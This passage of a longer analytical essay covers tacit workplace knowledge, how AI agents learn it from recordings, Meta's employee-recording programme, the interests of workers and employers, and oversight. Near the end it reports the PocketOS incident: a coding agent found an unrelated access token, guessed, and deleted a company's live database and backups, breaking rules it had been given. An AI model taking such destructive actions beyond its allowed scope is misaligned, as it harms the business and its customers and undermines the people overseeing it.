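The log rules out the first rule but fits both of the others, because Harrow has never sent an unusual invoice. Ten more years of the same log wouldn't help. The difference matters as soon as someone forges a $9,000 invoice in Harrow's name. Even a model that learnt to skip checks only on the usual order would keep paying without checking if the print room stopped counting boxes, whereas the clerk would hear about the change and start checking again.

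The log is also misleading about what happened. It shows no check on Harrow's deliveries because a colleague checks them away from any screen. It also omits options that the clerk rejected. If she turns down another supplier's discount for early payment because she has heard that the supplier is about to close, the log shows a payment on the usual date, just as it would if she had never considered the offer. Rare cases may be missing too. If one invoice in 5,000 is a forgery, a year's log has an 82% chance of containing none, in which case the model has no example of what she does when a check fails.

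The clerk could explain all this if someone asked, so her knowledge belongs at step 3 of the five-step scale. For knowledge like this, a recording is perhaps most useful as a source of questions. An interviewer who has seen the log can ask why she never checks Harrow, instead of hoping that she brings it up.

The veteran is different because he may sincerely give a false reason, so a model has to learn from his decisions instead. This could work if he is reacting, even unknowingly, to something in the files, such as an odd sequence of dates, but not if he is reacting to a name he once heard at lunch. Whether a model can copy a skill therefore depends less on whether the expert can describe it than on whether the record contains what the expert responds to.

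### Training on recorded sessions

Wang and colleagues collected recordings of people doing 22,625 tasks on their own computers, with an average of about 19 steps per task. Models trained on these recordings only to predict the next action had a 4.4% success rate on OSWorld, a test of general computer use, and adding more recordings of this kind helped little.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote out the reasoning missing from the recordings. For each step, it described the screen, commented on what had happened so far and explained why the next action made sense. A model with 72 billion parameters, trained on recordings with this reasoning added, reached 45.0% on a corrected version of the test. With the reasoning included, more recordings did keep improving the results. But the final models also differed in other ways, including how many past screenshots they were given and what else was in their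 training data, so the two figures don't measure the value of the reasoning alone. Neither figure shows how the same model would have done without any recordings.

Written reasoning probably helps because it links an action to a goal, and a goal is easier to carry over to a new task than a position on the screen. But the reasoning is still a guess, so a model asked to explain why the clerk skipped 50 checks might write that Harrow is a trusted supplier. That explanation is plausible, but a model trained on it would learn to pay the forged invoice. Guessing is less of a problem for the tasks that Wang and colleagues recorded, such as adding a table to a slide, because the reason for each click is usually visible.

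*Work2Skill* (2026) uses recordings without training the model. An agent studies the recording of a job and writes a skill for other agents to use. In the paper's motivating example, someone asks an agent to submit a reimbursement but doesn't say which internal website to use, which receipts to attach or what to check first. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer products that turn a recording into a skill.

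The experiment used 350 successful demonstrations, totalling about eight and a half hours. Four models attempted the same tasks with and without the resulting skills. With the skills, average scores rose by 4.7 to 10.5 points out of 100 on 64 office and everyday tasks that depend on a particular user's circumstances, and by 3.1 to 7.5 points on 286 OSWorld tasks. This is a cleaner comparison than the one in *OpenCUA*, but the gains are modest given that the agents had instructions based on a correct performance of the same task. The demonstrators were also carrying out test tasks, so they had no private agreements or long experience that could be missing from a recording.

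If a recording doesn't settle why a step happened, *Work2Skill* instructs its agent to write a check that the skill's user can make, or to admit the limitation. This is better than inventing a reason. A skill for the clerk's job could state that she never checks Harrow's $300 invoices, that the reason is unknown, and that somebody should look at anything larger. This works only if the agent notices that the reason is missing.

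Since recording people is expensive, some developers use videos that are already online. These videos show the screen changing but don't list the clicks and keystrokes. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) and *Watch and Learn* (2025) train a separate model to infer the user's actions from successive images, then use it to turn tutorials into training data. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a model trained this way on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings.

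Tutorials can teach an agent how to use a spreadsheet, but people make them for a general audience, so they leave out knowledge specific to one firm. They also cover some kinds of work much better than others. *CUA-Suite* (2026), which collects expert recordings from professional desktop software, describes the scarcity of good human demonstrations in specialised fields as the bottleneck.

### Learning from the best support agents

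The best evidence that a model can pick up experts' habits in a real workplace is several years old. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied customer-support staff at a large software company, most of whom worked in the Philippines. The staff answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat, and a typical session took 40 minutes. From late 2020, some received suggested replies from a system based on GPT-3. Its developer had trained it further on the company's past chats, labelled by how well each had gone, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Staff could use, edit or ignore each suggestion.

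Of the 5,172 agents in the data, 1,636 got the system, which raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour than before and did slightly worse on quality. New agents with the system were as productive after two months as agents without it after more than six. Managers chose who got access and when, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

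We would expect this pattern if the system had learnt from the best agents and passed on what it learnt, since the best would gain little from their own advice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the wording of chats, using a measure on which 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same in meaning. The similarity between low-skilled and high-skilled agents' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61 with the system. That is a fair amount, given that a high-skilled agent's own chats from before and after the system was introduced scored only 0.67. But changes in what customers asked about could also affect wording, so the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

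When the system occasionally broke down, agents who had used it for some months still handled chats faster than they had before they started using it. The improvement was larger for those who had used it longer, but only agents who had followed its suggestions closely improved. They had apparently learnt something from the suggestions, much as an apprentice picks up habits from a master who never explains them.

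It is less clear that the best agents *couldn't* have explained these habits. The system also linked to the company's technical documents, which are codified knowledge, and improved the agents' English. Nobody tested a version trained without the top performers' chats. The sales agents studied by Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues improved just by asking each other for advice, which suggests that good agents can put much of what they know into words. The best support agents' habit of asking more questions before offering a solution is easy to describe, though how they choose those questions may be hard to explain.

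Customer support is also unusually well suited to this kind of learning. The chat contains nearly everything that the agent and the customer said to each other, and the company knows how it turned out. The clerk's log has neither advantage. Even in support, the system cut the length of chats by only 11% for the rarest problems, compared with 14% for moderately rare ones. It made no suggestions when it had too few examples of a problem.

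Later studies disagree about who benefits. In an experiment at Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), 71% of low-performing service agents said an AI assistant was helpful, compared with 62% of high performers, though these figures reflect opinions only. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes an experiment by Jia and colleagues at a telemarketing company, where AI found promising customers and people then tried to persuade them. The top sellers gained most, while weaker ones faced harder conversations and wished for standard answers. Unlike the support system, which suggested what a good agent might write, the telemarketing system took over the routine part of the job and gave weaker sellers no help with the rest.

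### Does experience protect older workers?

If AI has mostly learnt what people wrote down, it should compete more with new graduates than with people who have spent years in a job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest this as one explanation for what has happened to young American workers. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes an earlier version of the argument, which contrasts book learning with the "idiosyncratic tips and tricks that accumulate with experience".

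The data come from the payroll company ADP and cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among older workers, and the gap among the young comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them.

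To test their explanation, the researchers scored each occupation on codified knowledge, mostly by the education it requires, and on tacit knowledge, mostly by the experience and on-the-job training it requires. Employment of beginners grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. After adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the first result is no longer significant, but the second still is.

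Critics have proposed other causes. As the researchers report, Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT appeared. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and employment, although the payroll data don't show this. Others blame higher interest rates, which make little difference in these data. But allowing for education halves the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 percentage points to 9. The gap is also smaller in national data, at about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll sample. The researchers present their findings as descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

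A further problem with treating this as evidence about tacit knowledge is that experienced workers differ from beginners in many other ways, including their authority, their contacts and already having a job. When firms cut back mainly by hiring less, people who already have jobs are safer regardless of what they know.

The support study also suggests that any such protection may be temporary. A chatbot trained on public text lacks the tips and tricks of one company's best agents, but a system trained on those agents' chats apparently learnt some of them. Experience would then protect workers only until somebody records it and trains a model on the record. Firms that do this could run short of new expertise to record, because they hire fewer beginners. At the support company, even the best agents came to follow the system's suggestions more often, and so contributed fewer solutions of their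 own for it to learn from.

### Practice in a simulated office

Some people think that copying experts will never be enough because real skill comes from practice. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar argument (*I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*). He gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay, and it correctly named him as the author but couldn't point to anything specific that identified him. He concludes that models, like people, have knowledge they can't state. Like Patel, he argues that people keep gaining such knowledge at work while models mostly stop after training, and that notes can't pass it on.

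This objection is good against notes but weaker against recordings, because a developer can train the next version of the model on recordings. A reader of Understanding AI, where Lee's article appeared, made a similar point and doubted that people do anything fundamentally different. Another replied that a professional's hunches are trustworthy because the professional has suffered the consequences of the wrong ones. That is a reason to want an accountable person, but learning seems to need only feedback about which hunches were wrong.

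Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, argue that tacit knowledge is essential for discovery, and begin with Goethe's remark that people learn by seeking and blundering. A reader replied on the Cosmos Institute blog that AI can already blunder in mathematics and programming, since it can run code, see a test fail and try again. Nobody has to write the tacit knowledge down first. Models' recent successes in mathematics support that reply.

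Developers would like to give agents the same kind of practice at office work. Reinforcement learning lets an agent surpass the people it first copied, but it needs a reliable signal of success, which *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* describes as rarely available on real desktops. For example, when the clerk pays a forged invoice, the screen still shows that the payment went through.

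A simulated office can supply the signal, because its designer knows which invoices are forged. The designer can also make rare cases common. If one invoice in 20 is forged, an agent that handles 1,000 invoices will see about 50 forgeries. The simulation could include unwritten agreements and reward the agent for asking about them. Such training may also help with tasks the agent hasn't practised, as it did when Trinh and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions. But we know little about how tacit skills carry over between contexts, as the economics blog Wyclif's Dust points out.

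Simulated colleagues are another weak point. Tang and colleagues found that real people leave out the fact an agent needs much more often than ordinary simulated ones do. An agent that practises with very helpful colleagues may learn to give up after one question. A simulated workforce also reacts to an unfair decision according to its designer's idea of fairness, so practising with it is a poor guide to what a real workforce will accept.

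An agent also can't learn from practice what the purchasing manager said on the phone two years ago. It might learn that an exception usually has a reason, so that it stops at a $9,000 invoice from Harrow and asks the clerk why she never checks Harrow's invoices.

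## Who is recording work to train agents, and will workers and firms allow it?

A model needs a recording of the clerk's screen to learn that she never checks Harrow's invoices, and it can learn why only if she agrees to explain. Employers and AI developers now want such recordings and explanations from many people. In April 2026, Meta began recording its American staff without giving them a choice.

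### Where the recordings come from

Workplace capture means recording what people do at work (screens, clicks, messages, documents) so that AI systems can use it. Much of it has come from paid contractors. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Scale AI built its business on collecting data about how contractors carry out tasks. Its co-founder Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI research, said in 2024 that no pool of valuable agent data was "just sitting around anywhere", so companies would have to produce it. A contractor can show a model how to merge two spreadsheets, but the task is set as an exercise, so it has no real client or office history behind it.

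Documents from real jobs do have that history. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, mentions reports from January that OpenAI was asking contractors, through the data firm Handshake AI, to upload actual presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs. The contractors were supposed to remove confidential material first. Each contractor therefore has to decide what a former employer would consider confidential, and the employer may never learn of the upload. The evidence for this scheme comes from press reports, whereas Meta has confirmed its own programme.

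Other firms ask their experts to teach a model directly. The investment firm Bridgewater wanted a model to pick out news and financial documents that might matter to its decisions. The columnist Sarah O'Connor reports in *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026) that versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT got this right only about half the time, and that better prompts didn't help. Bridgewater then used its own experts and data to train a smaller model, which was right about 85% of the time. Ford similarly rehired veteran engineers to improve its automated quality systems.

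Some firms are also building what Dan Adika, a software executive, calls a "company brain". Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) describes it as a shared memory that would let agents work like a well-trained employee. Staff have to put their own expertise into it.

| Channel | What it yields | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors performing set tasks | Clean examples of general computer skills | The history and customs of a real firm |
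| Documents from past jobs | Work that a real employer accepted | Rejected drafts and the reasons for changes |
| Experts training a model | Judgements that the experts may be unable to explain | Kinds of cases that nobody thought to include |
| A company brain | Facts and reasons in words | Whatever staff forget or prefer to keep to themselves |
| Recordings of employees at work | Real jobs, with their exceptions and mistakes | Phone calls, conversations and options that people silently rejected |

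### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta's recording tool, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related programs and websites, and occasionally took screenshots, according to heise's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*. Meta installed it only on the computers of employees in the United States. Meta said it wanted to train agents to use computers as people do, because models still had trouble with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote that agents would eventually "primarily do the work" while employees directed, reviewed and improved them.

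A Meta spokesman said the company would use the data only to train AI, not for performance reviews. He also said safeguards would protect sensitive content, but did not explain what they would exclude. When an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth replied that they could not do so on a work laptop, Platformer reported. Gmail was among the approved applications, so he suggested that anyone worried avoid checking personal email at work.

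Meta confirmed that same week that it would lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people. Many employees thought the company was asking them to train their replacements. In May, flyers calling the company an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" appeared in meeting rooms and beside vending machines at several American offices, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). The flyers pointed to a petition and cited the employees' legal right to organise. Colleagues in Britain, whose computers did not have the software, had already started a union drive.

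Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the programme at a staff meeting that month. Turner quotes him in *Meta Gives Workers Pause Button on Controversial Tracking Tool* as saying that models were learning from "watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average considerably more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. He also said that no human was looking at the data and that the company removed as much content as possible.

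At the end of May, the Reuters reporters Paul and Sterling showed that the collection went further than Meta had first described. It covered more than 200 applications and websites and captured emails and chat messages that people in other countries sent to American colleagues. Some employees working from home complained that the software used up their monthly internet allowance within days.

In June Meta made a small concession by letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for a full exemption. By then more than 1,500 of them had signed the petition, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. Turner reports that exemptions were meant for people such as remote workers with poor connections and staff who handle sensitive material.

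Meta suspended the programme on 22 June, after an employee filed an urgent security report. The recorded data had been accessible to everyone in the company. Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, lists private conversations, performance data and full prompts and transcriptions among the exposed material. One employee pointed out that thousands of staff had opened their tax and medical records on the same computers. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) attributes the exposure to Meta's access permissions, not an outside attack.

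In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and that Meta would make participation optional if it resumed. By then, more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition, a little over 2% of the 78,865 people Meta employed before the layoffs. Others may have agreed with it but been afraid to sign.

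The claims about MCI differ a good deal in how well anyone has established them.

| Claim | Evidence | Meta's position |
|---|---|---|
| It recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots | Internal memo | Confirmed the programme |
| It covered more than 200 applications and websites | A list Meta gave to staff | Confirmed the approximate number |
| It captured messages from people outside the United States | Meta's written answers to staff questions | Said it had told non-US staff about the tool |
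| It recorded clipboard contents and code changes, and stored data unencrypted | An employee's analysis of the log files, which others repeated | Called the analysis "fundamentally inaccurate" but did not answer questions about its claims |
| It exposed sensitive data to all staff | Internal incident report | Found no sign of improper access at the time |
| Its data trained Meta's models | None made public | Has not said |

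There is no good evidence that Meta broke its promise about performance reviews. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* describes a related claim, filed in July, that Meta used several internal AI systems to score employees' keystrokes, emails and documents and help choose whom to lay off. The judge declined to stop the layoffs and has not ruled on the merits. Even if the claim is true, the scores may have come from records other than MCI's, since the employee who analysed the logs found that Meta had added MCI to monitoring software it was already running. That difference would probably matter little to an employee who lost a job.

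### Clicks or context?

MCI could suggest that AI companies are short of tacit context, or only that their models are bad at using computers. Meta's explanation supports the second reading. A dropdown menu works much the same way everywhere, so a model that can't use one lacks a general skill. Meta also hopes to sell the resulting agents to other employers, according to *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026). Those employers would have little use for the private habits of Meta's staff.

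However, the recordings contained much more than an AI would need to learn how to use menus. The employee who analysed the logs thought they could produce an AI that knows "which dropdown to click", what to select, and which document to paste it into, which would take some knowledge of the job. Zuckerberg's reason for preferring employees to contractors also makes more sense if he wanted their judgement, because opening a menu doesn't require unusual intelligence.

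Low cost alone may explain the recording, since Meta was already paying these people to work. If just 1,000 Meta employees each performed 1,000 recorded actions a day, Meta would collect a million actions daily, more than twice the roughly 430,000 recorded steps in the whole OpenCUA collection. A company might collect this data without a firm idea of what it contained, in the hope that some of it would be useful.

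Meta's privacy measures would also have removed some of the context. The company said it separated the data from information identifying employees, and Zuckerberg said it removed content where it could. If this worked, a model might learn that people often read a message before they change a budget, but not whose messages they obey. MCI is therefore better evidence of a shortage of examples of people using computers than of a shortage of context.

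Bridgewater's results are better evidence about context, because its staff were teaching a model which documents matter to one particular firm. They do not settle the question either, since the firm changed the model as well as the information, and some of what the experts taught it may have been financial judgement that any investment firm would share. Reports that OpenAI wanted real spreadsheets and presentations suggest that developers are looking for more than computer skills, but they do not show that training on such files works.

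### Taylor's stopwatch

In the early twentieth century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor set out to collect what American factory workers knew. O'Connor quotes him calling it a "mass of rule-of-thumb or traditional knowledge", which workers had passed on by word of mouth or picked up almost without noticing. He sent managers to the shop floor with stopwatches and notebooks to time and record each stage of each job.

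Under Taylor's system, which he called scientific management, managers then used the results to tell each worker what to do, how to do it and exactly how long to take. The workers hated losing their discretion, and strikes broke out where firms introduced his methods. O'Connor concludes that Taylor's "knowledge grab" was really a "power grab".

She thinks that employers who want to train AI on professional work are in a weaker position than Taylor was, because they need their employees' consent and active help. This is true of what Bridgewater did, since an expert who doesn't want to help can label documents carelessly, and the firm may have no one else who can tell. It is less true of MCI, which could log clicks without employees' cooperation. Its launch memo told them that they could improve Meta's models simply by doing their daily work.

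A firm can therefore record some of what its workers know without their help, but this tends to be the part that shows on a screen. The clerk would still have to explain why she never checks Harrow's invoices, and that the arrangement depends on a colleague in the print room who might leave.

Recording may even reduce what a firm has on file. People who know a model will read their messages can have awkward conversations by phone, over lunch or, at Meta, during a 30-minute pause in recording. A remark about a difficult client that an agent could once have found in a chat thread would then exist only in two people's memories. No one seems to have measured how often this happens.

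### Workers who keep quiet

*Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, September 2026) reported that workers were keeping their expertise from colleagues for fear that companies would train AI on it. The consultancy Adaptavist surveyed 4,000 knowledge workers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. According to Information Age's *Knowledge gatekeeping now rife in the workplace*, more than a third said they were hoarding their expertise because they feared AI would replace their roles, and just under 40% said they were reluctant to train colleagues. Many also worried that their organisations would lose valuable knowledge when experienced people left.

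"Hoarding" could cover anything from lying about a procedure to not volunteering for a training session, so the share depends heavily on how the survey worded the question. People may also misjudge their own motives. Someone who never had time to write things down might cite fear of AI because it seems a more interesting reason. The figure also doesn't measure how much people hold back. A third of the staff could be withholding one trick each, or everything the firm depends on.

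A working paper summarised by Harvard D3, a Harvard institute that studies digital business, argues that workers may share less with an AI once they understand that what they tell it could later strengthen their employer's bargaining position. The paper combines a survey, a randomised experiment and an economic model. The workers surveyed also reported having a lot of valuable knowledge that nobody had codified.

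Secrecy probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Sundaresan concluded that people seldom deliberately withhold what they know, and the call-centre sales agents readily gave advice when asked. But they were advising colleagues in the same job, and doing so did not threaten their own jobs. They might have been much less forthcoming with software that could make their calls for them.

### What knowledge is worth once someone has copied it

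Jäger and Heining found that when an employee died unexpectedly, coworkers' wages rose, which suggests that employers pay for knowledge of their own firm. An employee who helps train an agent may be giving up some of that pay.

Suppose, using invented figures, the benefits administrator from the merger earns $60,000 a year and any other firm would pay her $52,000. The extra $8,000 reflects what she knows about this firm's records. She expects to stay for five years, so that knowledge is worth about $40,000 to her, ignoring interest. An agent that had it would save the firm $25,000 a year, or $125,000 over those five years. Both sides would gain from any one-off payment between $40,000 and $125,000, even if the firm then stopped paying her the extra $8,000.

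Several things make this deal harder than it should be. The firm can't tell what her knowledge is worth until she reveals it, and afterwards it no longer needs to pay. It also can't tell whether she has revealed everything. If it promises her a job instead of money, she has to believe the promise. That may be hard for employees at Meta, who saw the company announce a recording programme and mass layoffs within days of each other. If she expects to lose her job altogether, $40,000 is too low a price, because she might spend months without work.

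Her position is worse if she isn't the only one who knows. Suppose that five administrators share the same knowledge, and each stands to lose $40,000 over five years if the firm gets it. The firm offers $10,000 to the first one who explains it. If one accepts, the others lose their $40,000 and get nothing, so each has a reason to accept first. The firm could end up paying $10,000 for knowledge that the five together would not have sold for less than $200,000. They could avoid this by bargaining as a group. O'Connor reports that some trade unionists are already discussing how to use this leverage, and she expects experienced workers in jobs that are hard to codify to have more of it than they realise.

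Workers risk less by selling knowledge that keeps changing. The administrator can sell the fact about the payroll changeover only once, because it won't change. But a long-standing client will put up with different things from year to year, so someone would have to keep an agent informed. If a third of an expert's knowledge goes out of date each year, less than half of a copy made today will be current after two years (0.67² = 0.45), which gives the firm its own reason to keep the expert.

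Faisal Hoque's website, which gives advice to managers, recommends that firms say openly what they are collecting and why, including whether they plan to cut jobs, because people who suspect a hidden purpose will hold back more. It also recommends that firms make credible commitments to the people whose expertise they transfer, and keep them on to check, correct and update the agents' work. This seems sensible, but a company that does intend to cut jobs will find it hard to be open about that. Adika told Fortune that, for an employee, helping to build the company brain is "putting a sword on your neck".

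Workers can also gain from sharing. O'Connor points out that they might shape tools that are useful to them, and that higher productivity could bring better pay and more interesting work. But the gains may not go to the people who supply the knowledge. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the best support workers supplied the most valuable chats but became no more productive. Giving contributors a share of the savings would help, but someone would have to work out how much of an AI agent's success came from each person's chats.

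### Why firms hold back their own records

A firm that supplies its records to an AI company has much the same problem as the administrator. If the AI company trains a general model on them, what the firm spent years learning may help its competitors. Some firms accept this for a price or an early advantage. Platformer reported in April that Anthropic had agreed with the law firm Freshfields to build specialised legal tools that Anthropic could later sell to rival law firms. A firm with a stronger advantage to protect might prefer to train its own model, as Bridgewater did.

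Security is another concern. In the spring, a breach at Mercor, which supplies Meta with training data, put parts of Meta's AI training at risk and led to a temporary freeze on some of that work, according to The Next Web. Meta itself then exposed its employees' recordings. Because any screenshot can contain a password or a client's medical history, a collection of everything that staff do on their computers is unusually attractive to thieves and hard to clean.

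Many records also contain information that belongs to other people. A law firm's files hold its clients' secrets, and its contracts may forbid sharing them even if its staff don't object. An AI company could promise to let an agent consult the files while it works but never to train on them. The firm would then have to trust that promise, much as Meta's employees had to trust the one they were given.

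Software companies sometimes control access too. In May 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of its messaging service Slack so that outside developers could not copy customers' messages in bulk or use them to train language models. This gives customers some protection but makes it harder for rival AI products to search years of office conversation. A firm willing to give an agent its chat history may therefore find that it can't easily do so.

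### What the law allows

American law does little to stop an employer from recording work on its own computers. Heise reports that the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told reporters there is no federal limit on worker surveillance, though some states require employers to tell their staff about it. In eWeek's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements for AI Training* (2026), Ajunwa says such logging subjects office workers to the kind of real-time monitoring that delivery drivers and gig workers already face. The National Labor Relations Act, which the flyers at Meta cited, protects employees who organise for better conditions, which helps them protest against a recording programme, but it doesn't forbid employers from running one.

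An investigation by three American universities found that some of the most common workplace monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other details with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it (Bussewitz, 2026, *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*).

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an employer to have a legal basis for using personal data, to disclose what it collects and to meet strict conditions for sensitive data such as health records. Consent is a weak legal basis because employees can't easily refuse their employer. According to heise, Italian law also explicitly forbids logging employees' actions, and German law allows employers to record keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime. German works councils, which staff elect to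 represent them, also have a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour.

Meta kept its software off European computers but still captured messages that Europeans sent to American colleagues. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told Paul and Sterling that even limited or indirect capture could break the GDPR. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company can't freely use data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one, and Sardeli argued that an employee who writes to a colleague has not supplied the message for AI training. Meta had also told staff that it could not look up or delete an individual's data because it had separated the data from their identities. European law normally gives people the right to access their data and have it deleted. Meta told the Irish regulator that collecting European employees' data was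 not part of the tool's primary purpose.

Two sets of rules in the EU's AI Act protect workers, but neither directly covers an employer that records a clerk to build an agent and never uses the recording to judge her. The first, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that infer employees' emotions, with narrow exceptions. The second sets duties for employers that use AI to hire, assess or manage people, including human oversight and telling the workers concerned. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027.

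Carolan argues that European law protects individual rights and does little when the data's value comes from pooling many people's work. Ajunwa calls such data "captured capital", meaning that a firm takes it from workers without giving them a real choice and uses it to automate their jobs. Li Andersson, who chairs the European Parliament's employment committee, called privacy a "woefully insufficient" basis for regulating this practice. In December 2025, the Parliament voted 451 to 45 for proposals to restrict automated decisions about hiring and firing and to give workers more say in how firms use such systems. The European Commission has said a planned Quality Jobs Act may address the subject.

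A law could require consent, payment or negotiation with staff representatives before an employer uses recordings to train AI. Even a strict privacy law doesn't necessarily require any of these. If Meta could remove every name, message and medical detail from a recording, most of the privacy objection would disappear, but the employee who made the recording could still lose her job to an agent trained on it.

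## Does closing the gap make agents easier or harder to oversee?

Oversight is people's ability to see what an agent does, judge it, and correct or stop it. Suppose the merged firm gives its agent the administrator's explanation of the payroll changeover, along with thousands of other things its staff had never written down. The agent should make fewer mistakes, and the firm's managers can read the notes it relies on. But the agent also has more information to reveal or misuse, and the staff who check its work may slowly lose the knowledge they need to do it well.

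### Harm within the rules

An agent that doesn't know a firm's unwritten norms can do damage while following every instruction. If someone asks it to chase unpaid invoices, it might send a final demand to a client of thirty years whom everyone in the office knows to telephone instead. Its manager could not point to any rule it broke. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, agents broke constraints far more often when the constraints were unclear, but finished almost as many tasks. A manager who checked only whether the work was finished would have noticed almost no difference.

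Supplying the norms should prevent some of this harm and gives the manager a standard for judging the agent. But agents also break rules they have been given.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in the code editor Cursor. It was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume.

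The agent searched for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. In nine seconds, the command deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. The latest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

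When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked this or read Railway's documentation. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against guessing and one against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them.

The agent didn't know that the volume held live data, but it could have checked, so this was hardly tacit context. PocketOS's staff had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete databases. The agent could not have learnt that from them, however carefully they had written down what they knew.

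The agent's disregard of a stated rule therefore explains the deletion better than its ignorance does. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and its ignorance would have done no harm if it had obeyed the rule against guessing. The other rule is less clear-cut, because it covered commands to git, a tool for recording changes to code, and the agent's command went to a cloud provider. A person would have assumed that a ban on destroying code also covered customers' bookings, but nobody had written that down.

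The agent's own explanation of what it did is weak evidence, because a model can give a plausible reason that has little to do with the actual cause. Nobody has reported rerunning the job with the missing fact supplied.

Railway's account puts more weight on context. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that an agent's interpretation of its task can drift, and that the agent often lacks a person's sense of the difference between staging and live systems. Railway has an interest in this explanation, but Abdelwahab also admits faults on Railway's side. The token had the widest access Railway offers, and Railway's API deleted data immediately, while people using its website had 48 hours to undo a deletion. Crane wrote that Railway had no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, but customers could not easily tell which to choose.

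Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software. That delay would have saved the bookings whether the agent lacked context or disobeyed instructions.

### Notes that people can read

A manager can open a note about the payroll changeover, see that it gives the wrong year, and correct it in a minute. Knowledge trained into a model's weights is much harder to inspect. A developer can question or test the model, but the weights contain no sentence about payroll to read and correct.

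Written context also makes mistakes easier to diagnose. If the agent gets a service date wrong, the manager can check whether the relevant note was wrong, missing or ignored, and each needs a different fix. If the model had instead learnt the firm's habits in training, it would be hard to tell whether it had learnt the habit wrongly, never learnt it or failed to apply it.

Who keeps the notes also matters. *Context-maxxing*, a Brookings working paper (Taylor and Krishna, 2026), defines control partly as the ability to shape what information an AI system stores, who has access to it, and on what terms. Taylor and Krishna think people would have more control if they kept this context in their own computing environment instead of an AI company's product, though they present this as a claim for researchers to test. A firm whose notes exist only inside a supplier's product may find them hard to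 audit or move.

The weakness of this argument is that people may not read the notes, even though they can. Checking 10,000 notes at two minutes each would take 333 hours, or about eight working weeks, and some notes would be out of date by the end. A wrong note can also do more harm than one forgetful employee, because the agent applies it to every case.

The advantage also disappears for skills. A model trained on the veteran's decisions might learn to spot doubtful files as he does, but nobody could read what it had learnt.

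### A safety document for a team of agents

Firms increasingly divide work among several agents, which makes it harder to ensure they all follow the same norms. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager agent divided a programming job among eight others. Within each comparison, all the agents ran the same Claude model.

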